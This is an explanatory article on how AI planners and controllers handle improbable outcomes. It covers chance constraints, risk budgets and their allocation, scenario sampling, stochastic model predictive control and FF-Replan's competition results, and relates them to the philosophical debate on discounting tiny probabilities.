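# Chance constraints and low-probability pruning in AI planning and control

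## What does it mean for a planner to ignore improbable outcomes?

An automated planner chooses actions for a machine in surroundings that nobody can fully predict. Wind may push a drone off course, a wheel may slip, or demand for heating oil may jump in a cold week. Few planners consider everything that could happen. Many use a *probability cutoff*, meaning any rule that makes a system disregard outcomes, or tolerate harms, whose probability is below a set level. Such rules appear in control engineering, AI planning and text generation, and philosophers have argued about a rule of the same form since the eighteenth century.

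A small vehicle has to cross a room with an obstacle in the middle. It can go straight through a narrow gap between the obstacle and the left wall, or detour round the roomier right side. Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, gave this problem to their p-Sulu Planner with three different limits on the probability of hitting something. With a limit of 10%, the planner took the gap, and the total acceleration over the trip, which is roughly proportional to fuel use, was 1.21. With a limit of 1% it took the detour, at 3.64, and with 0.1% it took a slightly more careful detour, at 3.84. Almost all of the increase comes from the change of route. *Robust Combination of Local Controllers* (2013) describes the same choice for a circular robot, which takes a long safe route under a very strict requirement and a short "risky"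 passage under a looser one.

A limit of this kind is called a *chance constraint*. It requires a condition to hold with at least a stated probability, such as "no collision with probability at least 99%". The remaining 1% is the *risk budget*, and a *violation* is an outcome in which the condition fails, in this case a collision. A *joint chance constraint* covers several conditions or time steps together, such as avoiding every obstacle at every moment of the trip.

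The vehicle never ends up exactly where its commands would send it. A probability distribution describes the spread by assigning a probability to each range of possible positions. Ono and colleagues assume normal, or Gaussian, distributions. A normal distribution is a bell curve defined by its mean (here, the intended position) and its standard deviation (the typical size of the error). Larger errors quickly become rarer, but their probability never reaches zero. The chance of landing more than 2.33 standard deviations to the left of the mean is about 1%, more than 3.09 about 0.1%, and more than 4.75 about one in a million. A path through the gap runs close to a surface on both sides, so a larger share of the curve falls on the wall or the obstacle.

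The usual alternative to a chance constraint is to assign a penalty to collisions and minimize *expected cost*, the sum of each outcome's cost times its probability. Suppose the route through the gap ends in a collision 10% of the time and the detour 1% of the time, each the maximum its budget allows, and let $c$ be the penalty for a collision, in the same units as fuel. The gap then has an expected cost of $1.21 + 0.10c$ and the detour $3.64 + 0.01c$. These costs are equal at $c = 27$. A planner with a penalty of 20 takes the gap and one with a penalty of 30 takes the detour, although no one has decided how much collision risk is acceptable in either case.

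Ono and colleagues tested collision penalties on a simplified vehicle, with an obstacle placed at 100 random positions. With a penalty of 1, the planned path went straight through the obstacle every time, because a collision added less to the total the planner was minimizing than a detour did. With a penalty of 10, the probability of collision ranged from 9.6% to 100% depending on the obstacle's position, and with a penalty of 100, from 0.9% to about 12%. They chose these penalties themselves, and a higher one would probably have removed the worst cases, but without any guarantee and often with an overly cautious path. They also grant that penalties work better for a user who cares mainly about how much damage failures do. But a user who wants a firm limit on how often failures happen cannot get it by guessing a penalty.

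Crossing a room takes many commands, each with a random result. *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (2026) models a robot whose every move succeeds with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and slips into each of the two cells alongside with probability $\varepsilon/2$. Slipping into a shelf causes a bump, while entering a cell occupied by a moving obstacle causes a crash. A crash is a *dead end*, a state from which the robot can no longer reach the goal. The standard framework for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP), which lists the states, the actions available in each, the probabilities of the next state and the costs.

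The possibilities form a search tree, with a branch for each command that splits into a branch for each result. Four directions with three results each give 12 branches per move and about 62 billion paths after ten moves. Many of these paths lead to the same cell, and good algorithms exploit that, but the number of states can itself grow exponentially with the number of variables.

The probability, however, is spread unevenly over the tree. If $\varepsilon$ is 2% and the list of ten commands is fixed, the single path on which nothing slips has a probability of about 82%, and the other 59,048 paths share the remaining 18%. A planner that ignored those 59,048 paths would miss every possible crash.

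### Budgeting and pruning

Planners deal with the improbable paths in two quite different ways, which the phrase "ignoring small risks" tends to run together.

A planner that *budgets* keeps the harmful outcomes in its model, estimates or bounds their total probability, and accepts any plan whose total stays within the risk budget. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment for Chance-Constrained Collision Avoidance in Uncertain Dynamic Environments* (Mustafa, de Groot and colleagues, 2023) describes an example for a mobile robot moving among people. The robot runs several planners in parallel with different limits, estimates the risk of each resulting plan, and picks the least cautious plan whose risk is below a threshold. Estimating those risks requires keeping collisions in the model.

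A budgeting planner considers only the probability of a harm. A scraped bumper and a wrecked vehicle count the same if both violate the constraint, and there is no benefit to making a plan safer than the limit requires. A planner that minimizes cost therefore tends to use nearly all of its risk budget. In another simulation by Ono and colleagues, with limits of 10%, 0.1% and 0.001%, the plans had collision probabilities of 9.53%, 0.0964% and 0.00095%.

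*Pruning* means removing a branch from consideration before fully evaluating it. The planner then never works out what would have happened there. The same simulation included Sulu, an earlier planner that treats the vehicle as going exactly where its commands send it. Sulu left no margin around the obstacles, and its path had a 94.1% probability of hitting one. Each particular deviation that Sulu left out was improbable, but together they were close to certain to include a harmful one. (The figure is for the path as planned. In use, Sulu replans continuously from fresh measurements, which would presumably prevent some of the collisions.)

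An engineer can check a budgeted plan by simulating it many times and comparing the collision rate with the stated limit. A pruned plan has no such limit for the missing branches, so checking it requires a second model that still contains them.

Four kinds of system fit into this scheme.

A chance-constrained controller allows a limited probability of violating its constraints, and it uses probability to decide which outcomes to ignore. It often takes the form of *model predictive control* (MPC), which plans over a short horizon, carries out the first step and plans again. When the model includes random disturbances, the method is called stochastic MPC.

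*Determinization* replaces an action that has several possible outcomes with one or more deterministic actions, so that an ordinary planner can be used. The version of FF-Replan that won the 2004 planning competition kept only the most probable outcome of each action (Yoon, Fern and Givan, *FF-Replan*, 2007). This also prunes by probability, but it compares an action's outcomes with each other rather than with a fixed threshold, so an outcome with a probability of 45% is dropped if the alternative has 55%. A later version kept every outcome as a separate action and discarded the probabilities.

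A game engine that uses *forward pruning* skips moves that look unpromising, usually based on a quick estimate of how good each move is. It may therefore discard the best move, unlike an engine that only uses pruning that provably cannot change the result. Forward pruning has little to do with probability in the ordinary sense, because the opponent chooses the reply.

In *truncation sampling*, software prunes a language model's least likely next tokens (words or pieces of words) before drawing one at random. The model assigns the probabilities, which estimate how likely each token is to come next, not how good the resulting text would be.

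### Why engineers accept cutoffs

Chance constraints came out of the oil business. Charnes, Cooper and Symonds (1958), in *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents*, studied how to schedule heating oil production. Symonds worked for Esso Standard Oil. The schedule had to account for uncertain weather and demand, limited storage, several refineries, and minimum supplies. No finite stock covers every conceivable winter, so a requirement never to run short would have no solution. Charnes and Cooper (1959), in *Chance-Constrained Programming*, then set out the general method for planning over time under uncertainty. In *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (1963), they described it as permitting violations "up to specified probability limits". They also showed that, under certain conditions, one can convert such a problem into an ordinary optimization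 problem with no random elements, which lets a controller compute with a risk budget.

The heating-oil difficulty is general. Paulson, Buehler and colleagues (2015), in *Receding-horizon Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Hard Input Constraints*, point out that unbounded disturbances, such as Gaussian noise, almost surely push a system out of any bounded region eventually. Under that model, a planner with a risk budget of zero would have to reject every plan, including standing still. One could instead assume that disturbances have a maximum size and design for the worst case. Paulson and colleagues object that worst cases are often so unlikely that the design becomes overly conservative, and that finding the maximum is often impractical.

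Their own controller, which they demonstrate on a fermentation process for biofuel, must keep its inputs within their limits with certainty, since it sets them itself. It uses a chance constraint only for the state of the process, which also depends on the disturbances.

Limited computation is the other reason, and it mostly favors pruning. Röger and Keller (2018) note in their *Planning and Optimization* lecture slides that a determinized problem is often solvable in practice even when the original MDP is not. Budgeting can make the computation harder because the planner has to estimate the probabilities it will tolerate. The p-Sulu Planner took between 13 and 85 seconds to plan the room crossing, a trip of at most five seconds. Newer hardware would be faster than the desktop-class processor used then, more than a decade ago, but a vehicle that is already moving may still need a cruder method.

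### The same rule in philosophy

Standard decision theory tells a rational agent to maximize expected utility, the counterpart of minimizing expected cost. Smith observes in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* that the theory has no mechanism for ignoring small risks, even the risk of a fatal accident on a short drive to the shops. A large enough payoff can therefore outweigh any improbability. Kosonen, in *Tiny probabilities of great value*, compares a charity that saves one life for certain with one that has a probability of $10^{-26}$ of saving $10^{27}$ lives. The theory favors the second because it saves ten lives in expectation, although it will almost certainly save nobody. Philosophers call this preference *fanaticism*. In Pascal's Mugging, which Kosonen (2022) also discusses in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, a stranger offers a thousand quadrillion happy days in return for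 a little money. If the victim's utilities have no upper bound, the stranger can keep raising the offer until paying maximizes expected utility.

*Nicolausian discounting*, one proposed remedy, treats sufficiently small probabilities as zero before maximizing expected utility. The philosopher Monton named it after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who, according to *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, proposed it in 1714 for the St. Petersburg paradox, a coin game whose expected prize is infinite although few people would pay much to play. In Smith's version, the planner lists the possible outcomes of an action, removes those with a probability below a threshold $t$, rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one, and calculates the expected utility as usual. This procedure prunes outcomes without limiting the total probability removed.

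Proposals for $t$ differ enormously. Kosonen reports 1 in 10,000 from Buffon (his estimate of the chance that a man of 56 dies within a day), 1 in 144,768 from Condorcet, and 1 in 2 quadrillion from Monton. The rule also needs a way to group outcomes. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, imagines a game that draws a whole number between −1 and some very large $N$ and pays that many dollars. The game is clearly worth playing, yet every result has a probability below the threshold. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that procedures for separating such harmless cases from the troublesome ones face a dilemma, since one way of doing it brings back the fanatical verdicts. Engineers face a mild form of the grouping problem. Any exact position of the vehicle has probability zero under a normal distribution, so somebody has to choose a group of positions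 for the cutoff to apply to, such as all those that count as a collision.

### Three tests for a cutoff

A decision is *stable* if small changes in the estimated probability, the threshold, or the way the designer groups outcomes don't change it. The vehicle in the room switches from the detour to the gap at some risk budget between 1% and 10%. Near that cutoff, a small error in the planner's estimate of the collision probability can change the whole route.

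*Exploitability* matters when another agent is involved. An opponent who knows which moves or events a system skips may be able to steer play towards them, and an event's assigned probability is a poor guide to how often it will happen once somebody wants it to.

*Safety cost* is the additional harm caused by the cutoff, compared with a system that evaluates the same outcomes in full. It has to be weighed against the cutoff's benefits, which may be lower fuel use, a plan that is ready in time, or, with Gaussian disturbances, having any permitted plan at all.

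## How does a controller compute with a limit on the probability of failure?

A chance constraint limits the probability of failure. To choose steering commands that satisfy it, a controller usually converts the permitted probability into a distance that the planned path has to keep from every wall.

### From a probability to a distance

Suppose a vehicle is safe at time step $k$ as long as its position $x_k$ has not passed a wall at $g$. A single chance constraint with a permitted violation probability of $\delta$ is

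$$\Pr[x_k \le g] \ge 1-\delta.$$

A joint chance constraint sets one limit, $\Delta$, for all walls and all steps together. If the unit vector $h_i$ points straight at wall $i$, then $h_i^\top x_k$ is the vehicle's position measured in that direction, and the constraint is

$$\Pr\left[h_i^\top x_k \le g_i \text{ for every wall } i \text{ and every step } k\right] \ge 1-\Delta.$$

The joint version is harder to compute, but Ono and Williams consider it more natural for an operator (*Iterative Risk Allocation*, 2008).

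A designer can also write several joint constraints with separate budgets, which partly account for differences in severity that a single budget ignores. Ono and colleagues describe a small personal aircraft that flies from Provincetown to Bedford by way of a scenic area. The passenger accepts a 1% chance that the aircraft misses a stop or its time window, but only a 0.0001% chance that it enters a storm or a no-fly zone.

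The single constraint is easy to convert if the position error is Gaussian. Write the actual position as the planned position $\bar x_k$ plus an error with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The vehicle passes the wall when the error exceeds the remaining gap, $g-\bar x_k$. If $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most $z$, this happens with probability $1-\Phi\big((g-\bar x_k)/\sigma\big)$. Requiring that probability to be at most $\delta$, and solving for the planned position, gives

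$$\bar x_k \le g - m, \qquad m = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\delta).$$

The safety margin $m$ is the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the error times a quantile of the standard normal distribution. This margin is an exact conversion of the limit on the probability of failure. The same formula holds for a slanted wall, with $\sigma$ as the standard deviation of the error perpendicular to the wall.

With a standard deviation of 0.1 m and a limit of 1%, the quantile is 2.326, so the planned path has to stay at least 0.233 m from the wall. With a limit of 0.1%, the quantile is 3.090 and the margin is 0.309 m. In this case, reducing the allowed risk tenfold adds less than 8 cm to the margin.

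### One budget for many steps

Computing the joint probability exactly is much harder. For a vehicle that moves in two dimensions over ten steps, it takes an integral over 20 variables. Many planners avoid the integral with Boole's inequality, which holds for any two events $A$ and $B$:

$$\Pr[A \text{ or } B] \le \Pr[A] + \Pr[B].$$

The right-hand side counts the cases in which both events happen twice, so it can be too high but never too low. The same holds for any number of events. A planner can therefore give each wall and step its own limit $\delta_{ik}$, convert each limit into a margin, and satisfy the joint constraint as long as

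$$\sum_{i,k} \delta_{ik} \le \Delta.$$

The simplest choice is to divide the allowed probability of failure equally. If the limit is 1% over ten steps along one wall, each step gets 0.1%, and the margin grows from 0.233 m to 0.309 m.

These plans are more cautious than the budget requires, for two reasons. The first is the double counting, whose effect depends on how the errors at different steps are related. If they are independent, ten steps at 0.1% each have a true total probability of failure of 0.996%, so the double counting makes almost no difference. But position errors tend to persist, since a vehicle that has drifted left is probably still to the left a moment later. In the extreme case, where the same error lasts through all ten steps, the true total is 0.1% and the original margin of 0.233 m would have been enough.

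The other reason is that the budget is split equally among the steps. A vehicle that passes close to the wall at one step and is far from it at the other nine still reserves 0.1% for each of the nine. If it is at least half a meter (five standard deviations) from the wall at those nine steps, their combined probability of violation is below 0.0003%. Nearly nine-tenths of the budget goes unused, and the vehicle takes a wider path than it needs to at the step where it passes close to the wall.

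### Moving risk to the steps that need it

Ono and Williams divide the total allowed probability of failure into individual limits, and call the list of these limits a *risk allocation*. An earlier paper of theirs uses the example of a racing car, which can turn a corner faster by taking a riskier path. The car gains more by taking a risk at the corner than on a wide straight.

The planner has two levels. The lower level converts a given risk allocation into margins and finds the path with the lowest objective value that satisfies them. The upper level adjusts the allocation using a method called iterative risk allocation.

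1. Divide the budget equally among all constraints.
2. Compute the margins and find the cheapest path.
3. Sort the constraints. A constraint is *active* if the planned path lies exactly at its margin, so that the margin is holding the path back. Otherwise it is *inactive*. If all constraints are active, or all are inactive, stop.
4. For each inactive constraint, calculate the actual violation probability $r$ on the current path, and lower its limit from $\delta$ to $\alpha\delta + (1-\alpha)r$, where $\alpha$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1.
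5. Give the freed risk to the active constraints, recompute their margins, and return to step 2.

The table below applies this to the vehicle that passes close to the wall once, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and an error of 0.1 m.

| Round | Limit at each of the nine distant steps | Limit at the near step | Margin at the near step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.309 m |
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.55% | 0.254 m |
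| 2 | 0.025% | 0.775% | 0.242 m |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 0.8875% | 0.237 m |

Three rounds recover about 7.2 of the 7.6 cm that the equal split had added. Most of the gain comes in the first round because each further increase in a limit shrinks the margin by less. Raising a limit from 0.1% to 0.2% shrinks the margin by 2.1 cm, but raising it from 0.9% to 1% shrinks the margin by only 0.4 cm.

The cost of the path never increases from one round to the next, because lowering the limits of inactive constraints still permits the current path, and raising the limits of active ones only allows more paths. Ono and Williams show that the final allocation is optimal if every constraint is inactive. However, the algorithm also stops when every constraint is active, and then a better allocation may exist.

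They also prove that the upper-level problem is convex if the cost is convex and the budget is at most 50%. In a convex problem, any solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall, so a standard method that follows the slope of the cost would eventually find the optimum. They preferred their own algorithm because the slope is laborious to calculate and the standard method converges slowly.

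Obstacles make the problem non-convex, since a vehicle can pass on either side and the average of two safe paths may run through the obstacle. Ono and colleagues search over which side of each obstacle to take and solve a convex problem for each candidate. *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees* (2021) notes that a simple equal split gives every face of every obstacle a share of the risk at every step. But a vehicle outside a square obstacle only has to stay beyond one of its four sides at a time, so the planner can set the risk for the other three to zero without further optimization.

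A practical weakness of iterative risk allocation is that it needs a permitted path to start from. Dai, Schaffert and colleagues (2018), in *Chance Constrained Motion Planning for High-Dimensional Robots*, encountered this problem with a seven-joint robot arm. Their planner also starts by splitting the allowed risk equally among points on the path, but it then moves risk from points with some to spare to points that exceed their limits, and pushes the path away from obstacles at the points over their limits. It repeats these steps until the plan meets the constraint or it runs out of attempts. A later version, described in *Fast-reactive probabilistic motion planning for high-dimensional robots* (Dai, Hofmann and Williams, 2019), adds iterative risk allocation during the execution phase, when a permitted path already exists and the aim is to improve it.

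*Chance-Constrained Multi-Robot Motion Planning under Gaussian Uncertainties* (Theurkauf, Kottinger and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of allocating the permitted risk. One divides it equally among the possible collisions, and the other gives a larger share to robots that are closer together. In the test, several square robots, each 0.25 units wide, had to cross an area of 8 by 8 units with a collision probability of at most 10% per robot at each time step. The planner ran 50 times with each method and had three minutes per run to find paths for all the robots.

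With four robots and a simple motion model, the equal and adaptive splits both always succeeded, but the adaptive split took longer (35 seconds on average, compared with 19). With six robots, the adaptive split produced a plan in 12% of runs and the equal split never did. With a more realistic model, in which robots have to steer and accelerate, the adaptive split raised the success rate for four robots from 96% to 100% and cut the average time from 18 seconds to 10. Neither split could produce a plan for six robots with this model.

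These gains are modest, and changing how the same planner estimates the probability of a collision helped far more. Both variants used a crude estimate based on a set of straight-line conditions. When Theurkauf and colleagues instead added up the probability over a grid of small cells, the planner found paths for six and eight robots in every run with the coarsest grid, under either motion model and with the budget split equally. The excess caution in this case evidently came more from the probability estimates than from the division of the budget.

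*Iterative Decomposition of Joint Chance Constraints in OPF* (2020) is about optimal power flow, the problem of running a power grid cheaply within its physical limits. It combines an iterative calculation with an adaptive allocation of risk. Both reduced excess caution, but the adaptive allocation reduced it more.

### Random samples instead of a formula

The margin formula requires a distribution whose quantiles the planner can compute, but the *scenario approach* needs only random samples of the uncertain quantities, drawn from a model or taken from past observations. The planner draws $S$ samples, such as $S$ sequences of wind gusts, and finds the plan that best meets its objective while satisfying the constraint in every sample. The permitted probability of failure affects this calculation only by determining how many samples the planner has to draw.

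Let $V$ be the probability that the finished plan violates the constraint on a fresh sample. $V$ is itself random, because an unlucky draw can miss the dangerous cases. For a convex problem with $d$ decision variables, the standard guarantee is

$$\Pr[V > \varepsilon] \le \sum_{i=0}^{d-1} \binom{S}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{S-i}.$$

The designer chooses a permitted violation probability $\varepsilon$ and a small probability $\beta$ that the guarantee fails, and increases $S$ until the right-hand side is below $\beta$. A simpler rule, which asks for somewhat more samples than necessary, is

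$$S \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\beta} + d\right).$$

Suppose the limit $\varepsilon$ is 1% and $\beta$ is one in a million. With a single decision variable, the distance from one wall, the sum reduces to $0.99^S$ and the planner needs 1,375 samples. With 20 decision variables (two commands at each of ten steps), the simpler rule gives 6,764 samples. Near-certainty about the guarantee requires relatively few extra samples, since making $\beta$ a thousand times smaller adds only about 1,400. Reducing $\varepsilon$ tenfold multiplies the number of samples by ten.

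The scenario approach is also conservative. In the one-wall case, the plan must stay at least as far from the wall as the largest of the 1,375 sampled errors. If the errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, the median of that largest error is about 0.329 m, although a distance of 0.233 m would satisfy the constraint. The typical plan therefore has a violation probability of about 0.05%, a twentieth of the limit. The extra distance is needed because the guarantee has to hold for any error distribution and for nearly every draw of samples.

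For the mobile robot among pedestrians, Mustafa and colleagues draw samples of where each pedestrian might be and replace every sampled position with a straight line that the robot must not cross. Because collision avoidance isn't convex, they rely on a more general guarantee that depends on how many samples actually shaped the plan. A sample counts towards this number, $s$, if removing it would change the result. The designer fixes a function $\varepsilon(s)$ in advance so that

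$$\sum_{s=0}^{S-1}\binom{S}{s}\,[1-\varepsilon(s)]^{S-s} = \beta,$$

and after planning, the violation probability is at most $\varepsilon(s)$ with confidence $1-\beta$. This is a weaker guarantee for the same number of samples. If 1,375 samples yield a plan that depends on only one of them, and the designer has divided $\beta$ equally among the terms of the sum, the bound is about 2% instead of 1%.

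An older sampling method, Particle Control, lets a plan fail on a fixed fraction of the samples. This makes it less cautious, but Ono and Williams note that the plan is guaranteed to satisfy the original constraint only as the number of samples approaches infinity. Each added sample also makes the optimization problem larger.

### Planning again at every step

A stochastic MPC controller repeats the whole calculation before every command. It estimates the current state from the latest measurement, predicts the average and spread of the state over the next several steps, converts the risk budget into margins, and finds the best plan that respects those margins. Each repetition has a new risk budget. Later sections cover how these budgets add up over a mission and the possibility that the controller at some point finds no permitted plan.

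The examples so far kept the standard deviation of the error at 0.1 m for all ten steps, but errors can accumulate over the prediction and require larger margins. If each step adds a new independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1 m and nothing corrects it, the standard deviation after ten steps is $0.1\sqrt{10} = 0.316$ m, and the margin for a limit of 0.1% is almost a meter. In practice, the controller will correct part of the error along the way. Better controllers include these corrections in the prediction through a *feedback law*, a rule that sets how strongly future commands will respond to future deviations. A stronger response reduces the spread and the margins but takes more control effort.

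A fixed risk allocation can become a poor one as the vehicle moves and conditions change, so a controller can recompute the allocation at every step. The controller in *Stochastic Data-Driven Predictive Control with Equivalence to Stochastic MPC* (2023) does this with iterative risk allocation. It keeps a separate risk budget for each time step and iterates until the cost stops changing noticeably.

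Barbosa and Löfberg (2026), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection*, choose the feedback law together with the risk allocation. The margin is the product of the spread, which depends on the feedback law, and the quantile, which depends on the allocation, so optimizing over both at once is a difficult, non-convex problem. Earlier methods alternated between improving the feedback law and improving the allocation, with the other held fixed. Barbosa and Löfberg object that this isn't guaranteed to reach even a local optimum.

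Their controller instead has a menu of feedback laws, computed in advance. At every step it selects one law and an allocation in a single optimization. To make that manageable they replace the quantile function with simpler curves that slightly overstate the margin. They tested the method on a simulated vehicle with 125 feedback laws, a horizon of ten steps and a total risk budget of 15% for leaving the permitted area or entering a forbidden one. (Limits on the commands and on missing the target had fixed allowances of 1% each.)

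Without an obstacle, the fastest of the three formulations took an average of 0.31 seconds per decision, compared with 1.40 seconds for trying all 125 laws one by one. With an obstacle, the same formulation averaged 0.35 seconds, the other two averaged 4.9 and 9.2 seconds, and trying every law averaged 224 seconds. Each average comes from a single simulated trip with five or six decisions. The vehicle model advances in steps of 0.1, presumably seconds, so even the fastest formulation would need to be several times faster to finish each decision within one step.

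The objective in this test also included a penalty on risk, so the controller didn't necessarily use the full 15%. Raising the penalty tenfold produced longer paths that kept further from the obstacle. Barbosa and Löfberg show that a controller can compute an allocation and a feedback law together, but they don't report the objective value for the same trips with a fixed allocation, so their results don't show how much the controller gains from computing both.

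### How much of the permitted risk do controllers use?

As described earlier, the p-Sulu Planner used nearly all of its risk budget. *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) treats this as the mark of a good solution, in which the true risk of each constraint is within a small margin of the risk allocated to it. In many planners, the true risk is much further from the allocated risk.

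Mustafa and colleagues measured the gap for a scenario-based MPC controller that limited the collision probability to 5% at each planned step. They simulated 6 or 10 pedestrians, who in some settings walked straight ahead with some random variation and in others could also turn diagonally. They ran each setting 100 times and in each case estimated the highest collision probability anywhere along the planned paths. They then tested the combination of parallel planners described earlier, here with limits of 5%, 10% and 20% and a threshold of 5%.

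| Pedestrians | Highest estimated risk, 5% planner | Highest estimated risk, combined planner | Average trip, 5% planner | Average trip, combined planner | Runs with a temporary standstill, 5% / combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, straight | 0.9% | 4.5% | 18.2 s | 16.1 s | 16% / 5% |
| 10, straight | 2.1% | 4.5% | 18.9 s | 16.7 s | 21% / 10% |
| 6, may turn | 1.7% | 4.9% | 17.1 s | 14.8 s | 11% / 3% |
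| 10, may turn | 2.3% | 4.5% | 18.3 s | 16.1 s | 13% / 6% |

The 5% planner used between a fifth and a half of the risk its limit allowed. Leaving the rest unused added about two seconds per trip and caused many standstills. Neither planner hit anyone when there were ten pedestrians who walked straight on. When the ten pedestrians might turn, the 5% planner had one collision in 100 runs and the combined planner had two, which is too few to show which planner is safer.

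Loosening the limit by a fixed amount to make up for this slack isn't safe, because the amount of slack depends on the scene. On its own, the 20% planner had a highest estimated risk of 7.3% with six pedestrians walking straight on, but 14% with ten who might turn, and it had eight collisions in 100 runs in the second setting. The combined planner avoids this problem by checking each plan separately, and it still used the 20% planner more than 80% of the time.

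Theurkauf and colleagues also found a large gap between the permitted and observed collision rates. Their benchmarks permitted a 10% probability of collision at each time step. They picked some of their multi-robot plans at random, simulated each robot 500 times, and observed collisions in at most 2% of trips.

However, a low collision rate per trip doesn't mean that the limit per step guaranteed it. The pedestrian planner looks 20 steps ahead and permits a 5% probability of collision at each step, so Boole's inequality only shows that the total for one plan is at most 100%, which is true of any plan. The trips were much safer than that because most steps were far from any pedestrian and the robot kept replanning.

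Nearly all of these rates also come from simulations in which the errors follow the distribution the planner assumes. Mustafa and colleagues ran their planner on a real robot with two people crossing its path, and the highest estimated risk was 4.2%, but that was a single trip of 7.8 seconds. A later section discusses whether the unused part of the budget is large enough to absorb errors in the assumed distribution.

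## When does it work to plan for one outcome and replan if it fails?

A stochastic MPC controller replans before every command, but each of its plans still allows for a range of possible errors. FF-Replan, the determinizing planner mentioned earlier, assumes one outcome for each action in its plan and replans only when a different one occurs. It won the first probabilistic planning competition in 2004, where most of the other planners took probabilities into account. This method works well when an unexpected outcome only causes a delay, but badly when it makes the goal unreachable.

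### FF-Replan step by step

FF-Replan is built on FF, a fast planner for problems without randomness. Yoon and colleagues describe the procedure, which amounts to five steps.

1. Before starting, determinize every action that has random outcomes.
2. Use FF to find a plan from the current state to the goal in this simplified problem.
3. Simulate the plan in the simplified problem, and enter each state along the way in a table, together with the action to take there.
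4. Carry out the action for the current state and observe the real result.
5. If the new state is in the table, take the action listed for it. If not, go back to step 2. Stop at the goal.

Suppose a robot hand picks up a block 75% of the time and otherwise drops it on the table. The most-likely-outcome version, which won in 2004, plans as if the hand always succeeds. The later all-outcomes version has two actions, one that picks up the block and one that drops it, so FF can plan as if it could choose whichever outcome suits the plan.

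The most-likely-outcome version ran out of time on two of the larger block-stacking problems, while the all-outcomes version solved both. Yoon and colleagues' best explanation is that putting a block on the table normally takes two actions, but a failed pick-up does it in one, so FF could find a plan faster by including failed pick-ups.

The all-outcomes version takes an action only if it has a nonzero probability of leading to the goal, but it treats a probability of 1% the same as one of 99%. If one action reaches the goal 10% of the time and otherwise changes nothing, and another route takes two reliable actions, a search for the shortest plan picks the single action, which takes ten attempts on average.

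### The competitions of 2004 and 2006

Younes, Littman and colleagues organized the 2004 probabilistic planning competition and report on it in *The First Probabilistic Track of the International Planning Competition* (2005). Ten planners from seven groups entered. A server simulated the world. At each step, it sent the planner the current state, received an action and drew the result at random. Each planner had 15 minutes per problem to complete up to 30 trials.

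In Yoon and colleagues' results for 20 problems, the most-likely-outcome version reached the goal in 414 of 600 trials. The all-outcomes version, which they tested later, reached it in 532. Fourteen of the problems involved stacking blocks or delivering boxes, where the worst possible failure is a dropped block or a truck in the wrong city. The most-likely-outcome version succeeded in every trial on 12 of these, and the all-outcomes version did so on all 14.

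Replanning works well when the planner can recover from every failure. If a plan has ten actions that each succeed 90% of the time, all ten succeed on the first try only 35% of the time. But if a failed action changes nothing and the planner can repeat it, the planner always reaches the goal eventually, after an average of 11.1 actions.

Two tire problems show how much replanning depends on being able to recover from a failure. In one, the driver can choose between two routes, only one of which has spare tires along it, and a flat without a spare ends the trip. The two versions of FF-Replan each succeeded in 7 of 30 trials, while another entrant succeeded in all 30. In the other problem, the driver can also call for roadside assistance, at a penalty, so a flat never has to end the trip. Both versions succeeded in all 30 trials.

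The exploding-blocks problem is harder. Putting down a block may set off an explosion that destroys whatever is underneath, and if the planner loses the table or a block it needs, it can no longer reach the goal. The best strategy is to keep putting a block down on an unneeded one until the explosion happens, and only then build the tower. The most-likely-outcome version leaves explosions out of its model, so it doesn't plan for them. The all-outcomes version includes them, but FF can always choose the outcome without one. The most-likely-outcome version succeeded in 3 of 30 trials and the all-outcomes version in 5 of 30. The other entrants, including those that reasoned explicitly about probabilities, never succeeded.

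In a travel problem, however, the most-likely-outcome version failed in all 30 trials and the all-outcomes version succeeded in all 30. Each journey ends with a "complete" action that has only a very small chance of working, so the traveler repeats it until it does. The most likely outcome is that nothing happens, and if the model includes only that outcome, no journey ever ends and the problem has no solution. The simplified model left out an improbable gain rather than an improbable harm, a difference that a later section covers.

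Younes and colleagues had designed some of the domains (families of problems) to defeat replanners that ignore uncertainty. They say the replanner won mainly because a large share of the problems were ordinary planning problems with noise added.

The 2006 competition had nine domains of 15 problems each, again with 30 trials per problem. FF-Replan was not an official entry, but Yoon and colleagues ran both versions of it on the same problems. The table compares the two versions' success rates with those of FPG, the official winner.

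| 2006 domain | Most likely outcome | All outcomes | FPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 76.8% | 86.2% | 62.9% |
| Exploding blocks | 51.6% | 51.6% | 42.7% |
| Drive | 0% | 71.3% | 56.0% |
| Elevators | 93% | 93.3% | 76.2% |
| Pitch and catch | 0% | 53.6% | 23.1% |
| Random | 73% | 100% | 64.7% |
| Schedule | 0% | 51.3% | 54.2% |
| Tires | 69% | 82.2% | 74.9% |
| Travel | 7% | 100% | 26.9% |
| Average | 41% | 77% | 54% |

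The most-likely-outcome version, which had won in 2004, would have lost to FPG on average, while the all-outcomes version would have won easily. Most of the difference between the two versions comes from four domains in which the most-likely-outcome version almost never succeeded. For example, in the scheduling domain, some packets that the planner has to process arrive only rarely, so a model that leaves out improbable events probably has no solution. Even the version's 7% success rate in the travel domain seems to come from a single trivial problem, since 7% is about one problem in 15 and two other planners had the same success rate with an average of zero actions.

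The good results on tires and exploding blocks are less impressive than they look. According to *Probabilistic Relational Planning with First Order Decision Diagrams* (2014), the car in the 2006 tire domain had a 40% chance of a flat on every move, which should make a careless choice of route risky. But Yoon and colleagues examined their planner's success and found that many of the problems didn't require careful routing, and that the planner seemed to have been lucky on the others. The successful trips were also very short, averaging 2.7 actions. The exploding-blocks problems were much easier than those of 2004 because explosions mattered less.

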